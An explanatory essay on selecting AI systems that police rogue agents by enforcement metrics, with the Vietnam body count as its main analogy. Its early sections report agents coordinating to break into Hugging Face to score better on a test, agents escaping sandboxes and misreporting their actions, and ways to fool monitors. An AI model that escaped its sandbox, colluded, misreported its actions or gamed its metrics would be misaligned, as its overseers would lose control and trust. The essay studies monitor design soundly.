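# Choosing enforcer AI by enforcement metrics, and the body-count problem

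## AI systems that police other AI systems, and how people choose between them

An enforcer AI is an AI system whose task is to detect, block, quarantine or remove other AI systems judged dangerous. Its usual targets are agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with access to files, passwords, websites and other software. A rogue instance is a running copy of an agent that acts outside what its operators authorised. In autumn 2026, NVIDIA, Bitdefender and Microsoft launched tools against rogue instances within three weeks of each other. Anyone who builds or runs such a tool has to decide which version to use. The obvious way to decide is by results, such as the number of rogue instances removed or threats flagged. Armies and police forces have long judged their own people by similar numbers, often with bad consequences.

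The demand for enforcers stems from an incident earlier in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, states that they did so to try to perform better on the test. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that executives and security researchers mostly want to respond to such incidents with more AI, which would write the guardrails and investigate and stop the agents that get past them.

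### What the products of 2026 may do on their own

NVIDIA, the chip maker, launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. The company argued that controls have to be independent of the agent because agents at several leading labs had got out of their test environments, and some had misreported what they did (NVIDIA, 2026). The first part of the platform, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited outside access. It denies access by default and grants only what the declared task needs. NVIDIA's product page describes a supervisor program, outside the agent's own process, that checks each outgoing request and can let an agent read from a service but not write to it.

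The second part, Sentry, is optional and runs on a separate processor. According to NVIDIA, it can quarantine or stop an agent that oversteps its permissions within milliseconds (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). No person can approve a quarantine that quickly, so people act before and after it. Operators set the policies, and users can grant or refuse an agent's requests for further permissions, which Salesforce has arranged through Slack. When someone proposes a policy change, OpenShell can use formal logic to check whether the new permissions stay within set limits. NVIDIA intends the result for "human and AI reviewers", so an AI may review the change.

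Microsoft followed on 19 October with controls that its own announcement, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), presents as a way to contain the risk from agents. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) explains how they work. Every agent has a risk score, which rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the system restricts the agent further. It might first limit the agent to read-only access, it can hold more consequential actions until a verified human approves them, and at the top of the scale it isolates or stops the agent. A change in the score also triggers the Guardian Agents, a team of AI agents that investigate and then either recommend containment or apply it themselves.

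Microsoft leaves policy and the approval rules to people, but how much of a check this is depends on the customer. Guardian Agents are part of a larger security system, Project Perception, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* notes that customers will have to decide which actions require approval and how narrowly to limit each agent.

Bitdefender's AI Guardian is a smaller product, a free test version for Mac computers. Bitdefender (2026) lists tool calls, file access and the use of credentials among the actions it covers. Sugue (2026) explains in *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* that the program compares each attempted action with a baseline of permitted tools, files and actions, and returns a verdict of allow, flag or block before the action goes ahead. It logs every decision. Under this design, nobody has to approve a block at the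 time. Sugue also reports research cited by Bitdefender in which attempts to manipulate 20 leading agents through poisoned tools succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. So the "rogue" that an enforcer stops may well be somebody's ordinary working agent that an outsider has tricked, and it may look much like the agents around it.

These tools rely on judgement to different degrees. NVIDIA calls OpenShell's governance deterministic. The software applies a written rule, and if it blocks the wrong thing, the fault is in the rule. A Guardian Agent has to investigate and decide whether another agent has misbehaved. It is the clearest example of an enforcer AI among the three, and the choice between versions matters most here because two versions can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

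### The AI Leviathan

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed a far larger role for enforcers in an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that restrains any AI that defects. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a common power. Hendrycks also draws on the anthropological idea of a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which cooperators band together to stop defectors from exploiting them.

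AI systems vary, and people copy the ones that succeed and abandon the rest, so traits that help a system get copied will spread whether or not anybody wanted them. Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be bad, such as deceit and the pursuit of power. He argues that making individual AIs safe cannot solve this problem, because less careful developers will build others that outcompete them. The proposal is meant to address this with a collective of AI systems that restrains defectors.

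Hendrycks concedes that a system of many agents can end up pursuing goals that nobody gave it, because the parts work against each other. The example is the US government, whose Department of Agriculture ran a campaign for eating more cheese while another federal agency urged Americans to cut down on saturated fat. Hendrycks also concedes that a small group setting the objectives of a powerful AI could write in its own interests and use the AI to entrench itself, and that no test can screen out every form of deception. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered emissions during the official test and let them rise again on the road. An AI might likewise behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Operators are less likely to switch off the few systems capable of this, so the trait becomes more common over time.

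Hendrycks makes these points about advanced AI in general, but they also apply to the members of a Leviathan, which are AIs that someone has to choose.

### From a score to a survivor

In outline, the picking goes like this.

1. An operator has several versions of an enforcer. They may differ in the underlying model, in their instructions, or only in the threshold at which suspicion turns into a block.
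2. The operator runs them, either in staged tests or on live traffic.
3. Each version gets a score on some enforcement metric, which is any number used to judge an enforcer by its output.
4. The operator keeps or copies the versions that scored well, drops others, and perhaps retrains some. Then the cycle starts again.

A staged test lets the operator find every mistake an enforcer AI makes, because the operator planted the threats and knows which of the other agents are harmless. Nobody has that information for live traffic. But planted threats may not resemble the ones that turn up later.

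Software already makes some of these choices. TechRepublic reports that Project Perception selects among AI models by quality, reliability, latency and cost. Latency and cost don't measure whether a model contained the wrong agent, so such errors could count against it only under quality or reliability.

The fourth step covers two different operations. When an operator chooses among finished versions, the score works as a filter, which changes nothing inside any version and can at worst pick the wrong one. When an operator retrains a version on its score, the training process adjusts the model so that whatever raised the score happens more often. Suppose that ten versions exist and none of them would ever file a false report. Choosing the top scorer cannot produce a version that would, but retraining can if a false report occurs by accident during training and is rewarded. Repeatedly copying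 the winner with small changes falls somewhere in between, because each choice is only a filter but the changes add up. This can also happen quickly, since an operator can copy a program a thousand times in an afternoon, whereas a police force takes decades to replace its officers.

### The numbers on offer

Four measures come up most readily: removals, flags, response time and incidents prevented. They are not equally easy to observe.

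Removals and flags are the easiest metrics to count. An enforcer that logs its decisions, as AI Guardian does, already records both, but the log doesn't show whether each removal was right.

Response time is also easy to measure if the clock starts when the enforcer detects something. If it starts when the agent first misbehaved, someone has to find out when that was. Neither measure shows whether the quarantine was warranted, since an enforcer can quarantine a harmless agent just as quickly. Speed is still a selling point. NVIDIA promised to "quarantine agents that attempt to move outside their boundaries in milliseconds", and the phrase made the headline of Bomey (2026), *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*. Bomey adds that using AI to monitor AI will increase demand for the kind of chips NVIDIA makes.

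People care most about how many incidents an enforcer AI prevents, but no one can observe that number directly because those incidents never happened. NVIDIA has said that its platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). That may be true, and engineers could test it by replaying the attack in a closed environment with the platform switched on, which would be decent evidence about that one attack. A running total of incidents prevented, however, requires an estimate of what would have happened without the enforcer, and the people who make the estimate often have a stake in the answer.

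### Dozens of incidents, or tens of thousands

Even a simple count depends on first deciding what to count. Mills reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Bomey and Sabin note that the companies had made only dozens public until then.

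Part of that gap exists because many cases were still under investigation and had not been disclosed. Much of the rest seems to come from differing definitions. The larger figure includes failed attempts to get around a guardrail as well as successful ones, and internal tests as well as real-world events. Some of the tests were close to red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its model misbehave to find its weak points. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the labs.

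AI labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. A hypothetical 4% rate across 500,000 runs, for example, would produce 20,000. In one measured case, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, though the company stressed that the model could not solve the task in those experiments without escaping.

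If an enforcer were added to that experiment and credited with every escape it stopped, a rate of 1.5% would give it 3,000 successes in 200,000 runs without making anyone outside the lab safer. An operator could double the score by doubling the runs, or raise it further by counting attempts that would have failed anyway.

### Four outcomes and the terms for them

Laying out all the cases makes it easier to see what a count of removals leaves out. In this invented example, an enforcer examines 1,000 agents, 50 of which are real threats.

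| | Real threat | Harmless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer removes it | 40 correct removals | 20 false positives |
| Enforcer leaves it alone | 10 misses | 930 correctly left alone |

A false positive is a harmless case treated as a threat, and a miss is a real threat that the enforcer does not act on. Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real threats: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
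- The detection rate is the share of real threats that the enforcer catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the enforcer treats as threats: 20 of 950, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of its removals that were real threats: 40 of 60, or two thirds.

The last two figures are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Here the enforcer wrongly removes only about one in fifty harmless agents, yet a third of its removals are mistakes. The gap grows as real threats become rarer.

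The enforcer's log contains only one of these totals, the 60 removals. Splitting the 60 into 40 and 20 requires adjudication, in which someone other than the enforcer judges whether each removal was correct. The 10 misses are not among the removals, so the operator learns of them only by searching for them or when one causes damage. The removal count is the easiest figure to collect, but it combines correct and incorrect removals, and an operator in a hurry will be tempted to use it.

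Enforcement metrics are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. One way this happens is metric gaming, which means raising a score without doing more of what the score was meant to measure. An enforcer can do this unintentionally. If one version has a lower threshold for suspicion, it will remove more agents, and an operator who ranks versions by removals will keep it.

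### The body-count problem

The body-count problem is that judging people by how many enemies they remove tends to reward wrongful removals and false reports. The name comes from the American tallies of enemy dead in the Vietnam War. Enforcer AI could have the same problem wherever operators decide which versions to keep, copy or retrain by how many rogue instances each version reports removing.

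Nobody has yet shown whether the body-count problem arises with enforcer AI. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers selected versions of an enforcer AI by their removals and then checked how many of those removals were wrong. The existing evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns soldiers and police officers, who are an uncertain guide to software because they have careers to protect and can decide to lie. Antivirus programs and fraud-detection systems are more similar to enforcer AI, though most of them judge files or people rather than other AIs. Experiments on AI models trained to raise a score are the closest match to the retraining step, but those scores were for other tasks.

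## Why the version with the most removals can be the worst one

When rogue instances are rare, versions of an enforcer AI differ in their removal counts mostly because of harmless agents they removed by mistake. An operator who keeps the version with the most removals will therefore tend to keep one that overreaches, meaning it acts against targets outside its job. This can happen even if nobody wants it and no version cheats or misreports its count.

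### How mistakes come to dominate the count

Suppose that an enforcer examines N instances, with a base rate of b, a detection rate of t and a false-positive rate of f. Its total number of removals, R, is then:

R = N[bt + (1 − b)f]

The term with t counts correct removals, and the term with f counts wrongful ones. How much each contributes depends on the base rate. If half of all instances were rogue, raising either rate by one percentage point would add the same number of removals. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, where the base rate was 5%, a one-point rise in f would add 19 times as many removals as a one-point rise in t. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would add 999 times as many.

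A small increase in the false-positive rate can add more removals than a large improvement in detection. False-positive rates are usually low, and versions may differ by only a fraction of a point. But among a million instances with a base rate of 0.1%, ten extra points of detection add 100 correct removals, while an extra twentieth of a point on the false-positive rate adds about 500 wrongful ones.

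Here are two invented versions of an enforcer. Each examines 1,000,000 instances, of which 1,000 are rogue.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 1% |
| Correct removals | 800 | 900 |
| Wrongful removals | about 500 | 9,990 |
| All removals | about 1,300 | 10,890 |
| Precision | 62% | 8% |
| Rogue instances missed | 200 | 100 |

B makes more than eight times as many removals as A, so an operator who ranks versions by removals would keep B, even though about 92% of its removals are mistakes.

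B could still be the right choice. It catches 100 rogue instances that A misses but wrongly removes about 9,490 more harmless ones, so it is better if a missed rogue instance does more harm than about 95 wrongful removals. That is quite possible. If somebody loses ten minutes to each wrongful removal while an agent restarts, 95 of them take up about sixteen hours, and a rogue instance that breaks into another company would do far more harm. But if the removed agents were halfway through running a payroll or routing emergency calls, A could easily be better. To decide, the operator has to estimate the harm from both kinds of error. The removal count measures neither, and B's would be higher in both cases.

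Some versions would win on removals even though no stakes could justify using them. A version that caught no rogue instances but removed 1.1% of the harmless ones would make 10,989 removals, more than either A or B. A version that removed every instance would get the highest possible score, one million.

Removal counts rank versions sensibly when all the versions have the same false-positive rate, because any difference in the counts then comes from how many real violations each version detects. But the operator can only know the rates are equal by measuring them, and would then have little use for the counts.

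### The same pattern in real detectors

Test results for real detectors show the same pattern. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and flag sessions in which an outsider has hijacked the agent. These detectors alert a human analyst after the session has ended and don't remove anything themselves, but alerts add up in the same way as removals.

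Half of the test sessions contained a hijack, which is probably far more than a company would see in practice. Abbasi and colleagues therefore used each detector's error rates to calculate how it would perform if only 2% of sessions, or 20 in every 1,000, contained one. The table lists six of the results, sorted by number of alerts. AlignmentCheck, which appears twice, is a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set.

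| Detector | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision | Hijacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck, run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 324 | 5% | 87% |
| Simple statistical model of the agent's behaviour | 294 | 5% | 80% |
| AlignmentCheck, run on Llama 3.3 70B | 233 | 7% | 85% |
| Simple statistical model of behaviour and tools used | 203 | 8% | 77% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls | 58 | 24% | 68% |
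| Classifier that reads the full text of the session | 15 | 100% | 76% |

Sorting by alerts puts the least precise detectors at the top and the most precise at the bottom. The detector with the most alerts also catches the most hijacks, so choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing version B. But the behaviour model in the second row ranks above the Llama monitor because it raises more alerts, even though it catches fewer hijacks and flags more harmless sessions.

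The classifier in the last row has perfect precision only because of a flaw in the test data, in which each type of session had its own telltale wording. The pattern holds without that classifier, and it gets worse as hijacks become rarer. At a hijack rate of 0.1%, Abbasi and colleagues calculate a precision of 0.4% for the model of behaviour and tools, so about one alert in 250 would be right.

An operator is unlikely to know the true base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour before it happens, assumes 8%. This is the rate at which users send malicious queries, which it treats as the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that only just met both thresholds would wrongly flag about 2.8% of harmless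 cases. If the real base rate were 0.1%, fewer than 3% of that monitor's flags would be right.

### Selecting again and again

Now suppose the operator chooses repeatedly instead of once, starting with version A and copying the version with the most removals each round. The copies differ slightly in how suspicious they are, and each winner's false-positive rate is 1.5 times the previous winner's. The detection rate stays at 80%. All of these numbers are invented.

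| Round | False-positive rate | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05% | 500 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 750 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 1,120 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 1,690 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2,530 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.38% | 3,790 | 17% |

After five rounds, the enforcer makes about 3,800 wrongful removals each time it runs. Better detection could not have added as many removals, because only 1,000 instances are rogue. A copy that went from detecting 80% of them to detecting all of them would make 200 more removals, whereas the first round's increase in false positives adds about 250.

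The factor of 1.5 sets the speed of the decline. With a factor of 1.1, it would take about 21 rounds to reach the same point. Nothing in the example stops the decline, but in a real company, complaints from the owners of removed agents or a second metric that the operator watches might.

### Laboratories selected for their publications

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated this kind of repeated selection among scientists. They asked whether rewarding laboratories for the number of papers they publish would make their methods worse even if every scientist were honest. In their model, nobody cheats or changes methods in order to publish more.

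The simulation contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, 10% of which are true. Each laboratory has a power W, the probability that it recognises a true hypothesis, which corresponds to an enforcer's detection rate. It also has a level of effort e, from 1 to 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. Its false-positive rate α is:

α = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

A laboratory with higher power also makes more false discoveries unless it puts in more effort. But effort takes time, so rigorous laboratories test fewer hypotheses. Every laboratory starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

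Laboratories can always publish new positive findings but never new negative ones. At the end of each step, one of the older laboratories closes. A new one replaces it, copying the methods of a laboratory that has earned a lot from its publications, sometimes with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million steps and averaged the results over 50 runs.

Smaldino and McElreath first held effort constant and let power change. Power and the false-positive rate both climbed to 100%, so every laboratory confirmed every hypothesis it tested. They call this case unrealistic, because no research group could get away with it. They then fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change. Effort declined and false discoveries increased. According to the formula, a laboratory at the lowest possible effort has a false-positive rate of 67%, and 88% of its positive findings are false,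 up from 36% at the start. It also publishes nearly nine times as fast.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having laboratories check each other's findings slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. The penalty for a failed check was 100 times the reward for a publication. Even when half of all studies were checks, effort still fell to its minimum, because a few careless laboratories escaped detection and had the best records of all. Audits alone may therefore not fix the problem.

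In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) independently rebuilt the simulation from its written description. The original authors joined the project only later. The main result held up, and the false-positive rate again rose to 0.67. The team also found a coding error in the part of the original where laboratories could vary how often they checked earlier work. With the error fixed, checking rose to nearly 100% of studies and then fell, while effort declined as before. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* and stood by their conclusions.

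The simulation resembles the choice between enforcers quite closely. The probability that a laboratory gets a positive result is bW + (1 − b)α, which is the removal formula for a single instance with different letters. Leaving a harmless agent alone adds nothing to a removal count, just as a negative finding adds nothing to a laboratory's publications. Software also passes on its settings more exactly than a professor passes on habits to students. If rogue instances make up less than 10% of the total, which was the share of true hypotheses in the simulation, selection will favour false positives even more strongly. Smaldino and two other colleagues argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019) that the decline needs only a bottleneck in hiring and promotion where success is linked to numbers that people can exploit. Keeping one version out of twenty is the same kind of bottleneck.

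Enforcement also differs from science in important ways. A false finding can sit in a journal for years before anybody checks it, but a wrongful removal stops somebody's agent, and the owner may complain the same day. Staged tests also show an operator every mistake, whereas scientists don't know in advance which hypotheses are true. Finally, an enforcer may be able to investigate more carefully without removing fewer instances, by using more computing power. This last difference probably matters least, because Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up output, and removal counts already meet the first condition.

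The simulated laboratories also succeed or fail mainly by their publications. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real careers also depend on other things, such as the quality of the work, and that in some fields this may be enough to prevent the decline. For enforcers, too, much would depend on whether complaints about wrongful removals reach the person who chooses between versions, and whether that person takes them into account.

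### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Rare threats are only one reason a removal count can mislead. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a metric stops being a good measure of a goal once people use it to make choices: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

#### Regressional: luck and the optimizer's curse

Every score contains some luck. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so a version with a very high score is probably good but probably also lucky. They argue that this is unavoidable with any inexact metric. For example, if identical copies of an enforcer watched different parts of a network for a week, the copy assigned to the part with the most rogue instances would score highest.

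Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse, and it grows with the number of options. If 20 versions are equally good and the noise in their scores follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations of that noise above the version's true quality. With three versions, the figure is 0.85.

This error can be large in a small test. Suppose an operator tests 20 versions on 50 planted threats, and each version would catch 80% of threats in the long run. The winner will typically catch about 45 of the 50, or 90%, but it will still catch only about 80% afterward.

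The curse fades when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of noise. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the disappointment falls to 0.54, and the person choosing picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the disappointment is only 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. (Their original paper, from 2006, had put the middle figure at 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

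Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within each score's margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that could publish only the better result would have gained four places by luck. Some companies could do that, and Meta privately tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

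Luck alone doesn't make choosing by score a bad idea. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a site about AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with a counterexample in which the metric and the goal are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution. The option with the highest score is then still the best bet, though it will be less good than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same general point, that Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful.

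Choosing by score is riskier when some scores are much noisier than others. Arbital gives the example of five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five that lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. The highest estimate will probably belong to one of the losing actions. Similarly, an erratic enforcer that removes very few instances one week and thousands the next is more likely to top a weekly ranking than a steady one.

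*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains Smith and Winkler's remedy. Before choosing, the operator moves each score towards what seemed likely before the test, and moves noisier scores further. This can change which version wins, but it requires a decent estimate of how noisy each score is. It also does nothing about false positives, because version B would outscore version A even if luck affected neither score.

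#### Extremal: when the count goes past the number of rogues

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. Among versions that each remove a few hundred instances, more removals may well mean more rogue instances caught. But in the example with a million instances, only 1,000 are rogue, so any count above 1,000 must include mistakes. Choosing the version with the highest count favors versions in that range.

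*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on when selecting harder for a metric does harm. The outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error, which is the gap between the metric and the goal. If they are more common in the goal, harder selection remains useful. As they become more common in the error, it first becomes useless and then harmful. Removals look like a bad case by this reasoning, because correct removals cannot exceed 1,000 but wrongful ones can reach 999,000.

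In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a condition under which maximising a metric leaves people worse off than doing nothing. When a metric covers only some of the things people value, and all of those things compete for limited resources, maximising it drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. If one of the neglected things is currently above that level, and losing it completely would be worse than the current situation whatever else improved, maximising the metric eventually does net harm.

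A removal count leaves out the harmless agents that keep running. The version with the highest possible count removes all of them, and hardly anyone would prefer that to having no enforcer, so the condition for Neth's result seems to hold here. But the result concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins. Choosing by removals might improve matters for a few rounds first. Neth suggests that people stop optimising when they notice things getting worse. With an enforcer, they can notice this only if somebody is watching what happens to the harmless agents.

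#### Causal: when acting on the system changes the count

In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, the windmills slow the wind and the model stops being accurate.

If another program automatically restarts any agent that stops, an enforcer could remove the same rogue agent repeatedly. Its removal count would climb even though the agent keeps coming back. A staged test in which each planted threat appears only once would not reveal this problem. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim expects causal mistakes in general to appear in full deployment rather than in limited tests, because test environments are usually simple and well specified.

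An operator can also directly weaken the link between how many removals a version makes and how good it is at finding rogue instances. Suppose the versions that catch the most rogues happen to make the most removals, and the operator responds by lowering the threshold for suspicion in every version. All the counts go up, but they now largely reflect the operator's setting and are a much weaker guide to which version is good at finding rogues.

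#### Adversarial: when somebody else wants a different result

Unlike the regressional, extremal and causal forms, adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a different goal. An attacker who knew that an operator kept the version with the most removals could send crude, worthless rogue agents towards a version that is bad at spotting more sophisticated ones. That version would remove the decoys, win the ranking and stay in place for the real attack. All of its removals might even be correct, so checking them for false positives would not expose the trick.

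The other person might also be someone the operator is trying to motivate. A vendor paid for each removal, for instance, would have a reason to ship a version with a lower threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. The operator's own reward creates the incentive to distort the count, as happened in many of the armies and police forces that rewarded people for their numbers.

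## Vietnam body counts: when those being scored decide who counts as the enemy

The American command in Vietnam counted enemy dead partly because it had no front line to track. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts the war with the Normandy campaign of 1944, when commanders could measure progress by troops ashore, hedgerows taken and territory held. In South Vietnam the enemy could be anywhere, and holding ground was little evidence of progress.

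At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, a list of goals for the year. Several concerned the safety of the population, and another was attrition, which meant wearing down enemy forces as fast as North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, could replace them. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first. The command hoped to reach a "crossover point", after which enemy losses would exceed new recruits. To tell whether it had reached that point, it needed an estimate of enemy dead.

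McNamara later defended the count by arguing that "things you can count, you ought to count", including deaths in a war of attrition. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, quote this defence and note that official statistics put the crossover point in December 1966. The last US combat units did not leave until 1973.

The calculation was valid only if the dead were enemy soldiers, but the people who classified them were themselves judged by the count.

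### How a count travelled up

In 1968, American soldiers killed more than 500 civilians at My Lai. According to a history from the American Empire Project, the military first announced a battle in which 128 enemy troops and no Americans had died. Westmoreland congratulated the unit on the "heavy blows" it had struck, and the division's commander praised its "aggressiveness".

An investigation published by Type Investigations (2008) describes in more detail how the Ninth Infantry Division, which fought in the Mekong Delta, produced its body counts. It draws on declassified Army files, interviews with veterans, and three letters that an anonymous "Concerned Sergeant" sent to senior generals in 1970 and 1971.

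Some of the labelling happened in helicopters, and on one flight the people aboard chose the targets, killed them, classified them and counted them. Major William Taylor recalled flying over rice fields with Colonel Ira Hunt, deputy to the division's commander, when the door gunner opened fire. Hunt told Taylor that they had just killed two Viet Cong, and he reported the deaths for the body count. Taylor asked how Hunt knew, since the two had shown no weapons, and Hunt pointed to their black pajamas. When Taylor objected that farm workers wore those too, Hunt replied that around there only the Viet Cong did.

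The Concerned Sergeant described similar rules on the ground. Troops shot anyone who ran, and helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he took fright and ran. The hovering could therefore cause the running that troops took as proof that a man was an enemy. The sergeant also described an artillery observer who refused to fire on a village because it was in a protected populated area. The battalion commander falsely declared that the unit was in contact with the enemy, and the observer fired. The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians but thought such an order would not have changed the results.

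Command posts kept "box scores" of the dead on large chalkboards, and high scores could bring medals, promotions and time away from the fighting. The Army's acting general counsel asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review the sergeant's first letter, and the veteran supported its claims. The veteran wrote that a tour in Vietnam could make or destroy an officer's career, and that if rewards also depended on the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible".

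In April 1969 the division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, was promoted on this record to lead II Field Force, then the largest American combat command in the world. Buckley (1972), in *Pacification's Deadly Price*, a report for *Newsweek*, notes that General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, called the division's performance "magnificent" when he promoted Ewell. The body count may not have been the only reason for the promotion, but Taylor remembered it as the division's most important measure of success. Hunt, who retired as a major general, denied in 2006 that troops would shoot civilians to raise a count. In a 1974 book, Ewell and Hunt had also denied being obsessed with body counts, but several officers who served with them remember otherwise.

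### 10,899 dead and 748 weapons

From December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Division carried out Operation Speedy Express to bring much of the Mekong Delta under the South Vietnamese government's control. The division reported killing 10,899 enemy troops, while 267 Americans died. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 enemy deaths it reported.

Alex Shimkin of *Newsweek* noticed the ratio in the US command's documents in 1971 and investigated it with Buckley. An American official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the dead must have been noncombatants. The Army's Inspector General put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. If those were all deaths and all of them were included in the count, its precision was between 36% and 54%. This range is rough because "casualties" can include the wounded.

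The weapons count was a useful check because it did not depend on anyone's judgement of who the dead were. A soldier could report a dead farmer as a guerrilla, but the sergeant explained that units had to hand in any weapon they reported, and an unarmed farmer left no rifle to hand in. Buckley found overwhelming evidence that nearly all the Viet Cong were well armed. If the dead had mostly been guerrillas, the division should have collected far more weapons.

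One officer explained to Buckley that the guerrillas died before they could reach their weapons, and a spokesman for the command said that many had no firearms of their own. The sergeant said troops reported that weapons had been destroyed by bullets or had fallen into canals and flooded fields, but pointed out that in the dry season many of the canals and all the rice fields had no water.

Buckley also checked hospital records, which were kept by people with no stake in the body count. During the operation, the civilian hospital in Ben Tre treated 1,882 civilians with war wounds. American fire had wounded 1,431 of them (76%) and Viet Cong fire 451. In March 1969, when the division claimed a record of more than 3,000 kills, American fire accounted for 343 of the wounded (93%) and Viet Cong fire for 25. One hospital cannot represent the whole delta, but the higher American share that month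 is what one would expect if many of the extra kills were civilians.

The weapons ratio cannot show exactly how many of the dead were civilians, because guerrillas might carry off a dead comrade's rifle or a bomb might destroy it. The ratio is probably more useful for comparing units that fought in similar conditions. Major Edwin Deagle analysed the division's statistics and found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40% of the weapons, about six times the average for the other nine. He was that battalion's second in command, so he had a reason to like the result. The military assumed that everyone in a free-fire zone was an enemy, and a medic recalled that even in this battalion, troops treated anyone in such a zone as "fair game".

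Louis Janowski, an American adviser in the delta, made a blunter estimate in 1970 after flying on another set of helicopter missions. He wrote that if 8% of the people in an area were Viet Cong, then about 8% of the people killed were Viet Cong. If he was right, the crews' precision was no higher than the base rate, which is what they would have achieved by picking targets at random. Janowski was reporting his impression and had not measured the rate.

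The command had its own figures for the weapons ratio and could have used them. David Hackworth, who commanded a battalion in the division, recalled that Hunt once recommended a citation because of a huge ratio of enemy to American dead. Hunt did not mention that the division had captured fewer weapons per enemy killed than any other in Vietnam. When Buckley asked about Speedy Express, the command confirmed the ratio of bodies to weapons but maintained that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. The Army had already dropped its inquiry into the sergeant's letters in September 1971, when it had barely begun.

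### What officers thought of the numbers

Many generals distrusted the counts too. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64% completed it. Of these, 61% called body counts "often inflated", and 55% thought the kill ratio (enemy to American deaths) was a misleading measure of progress.

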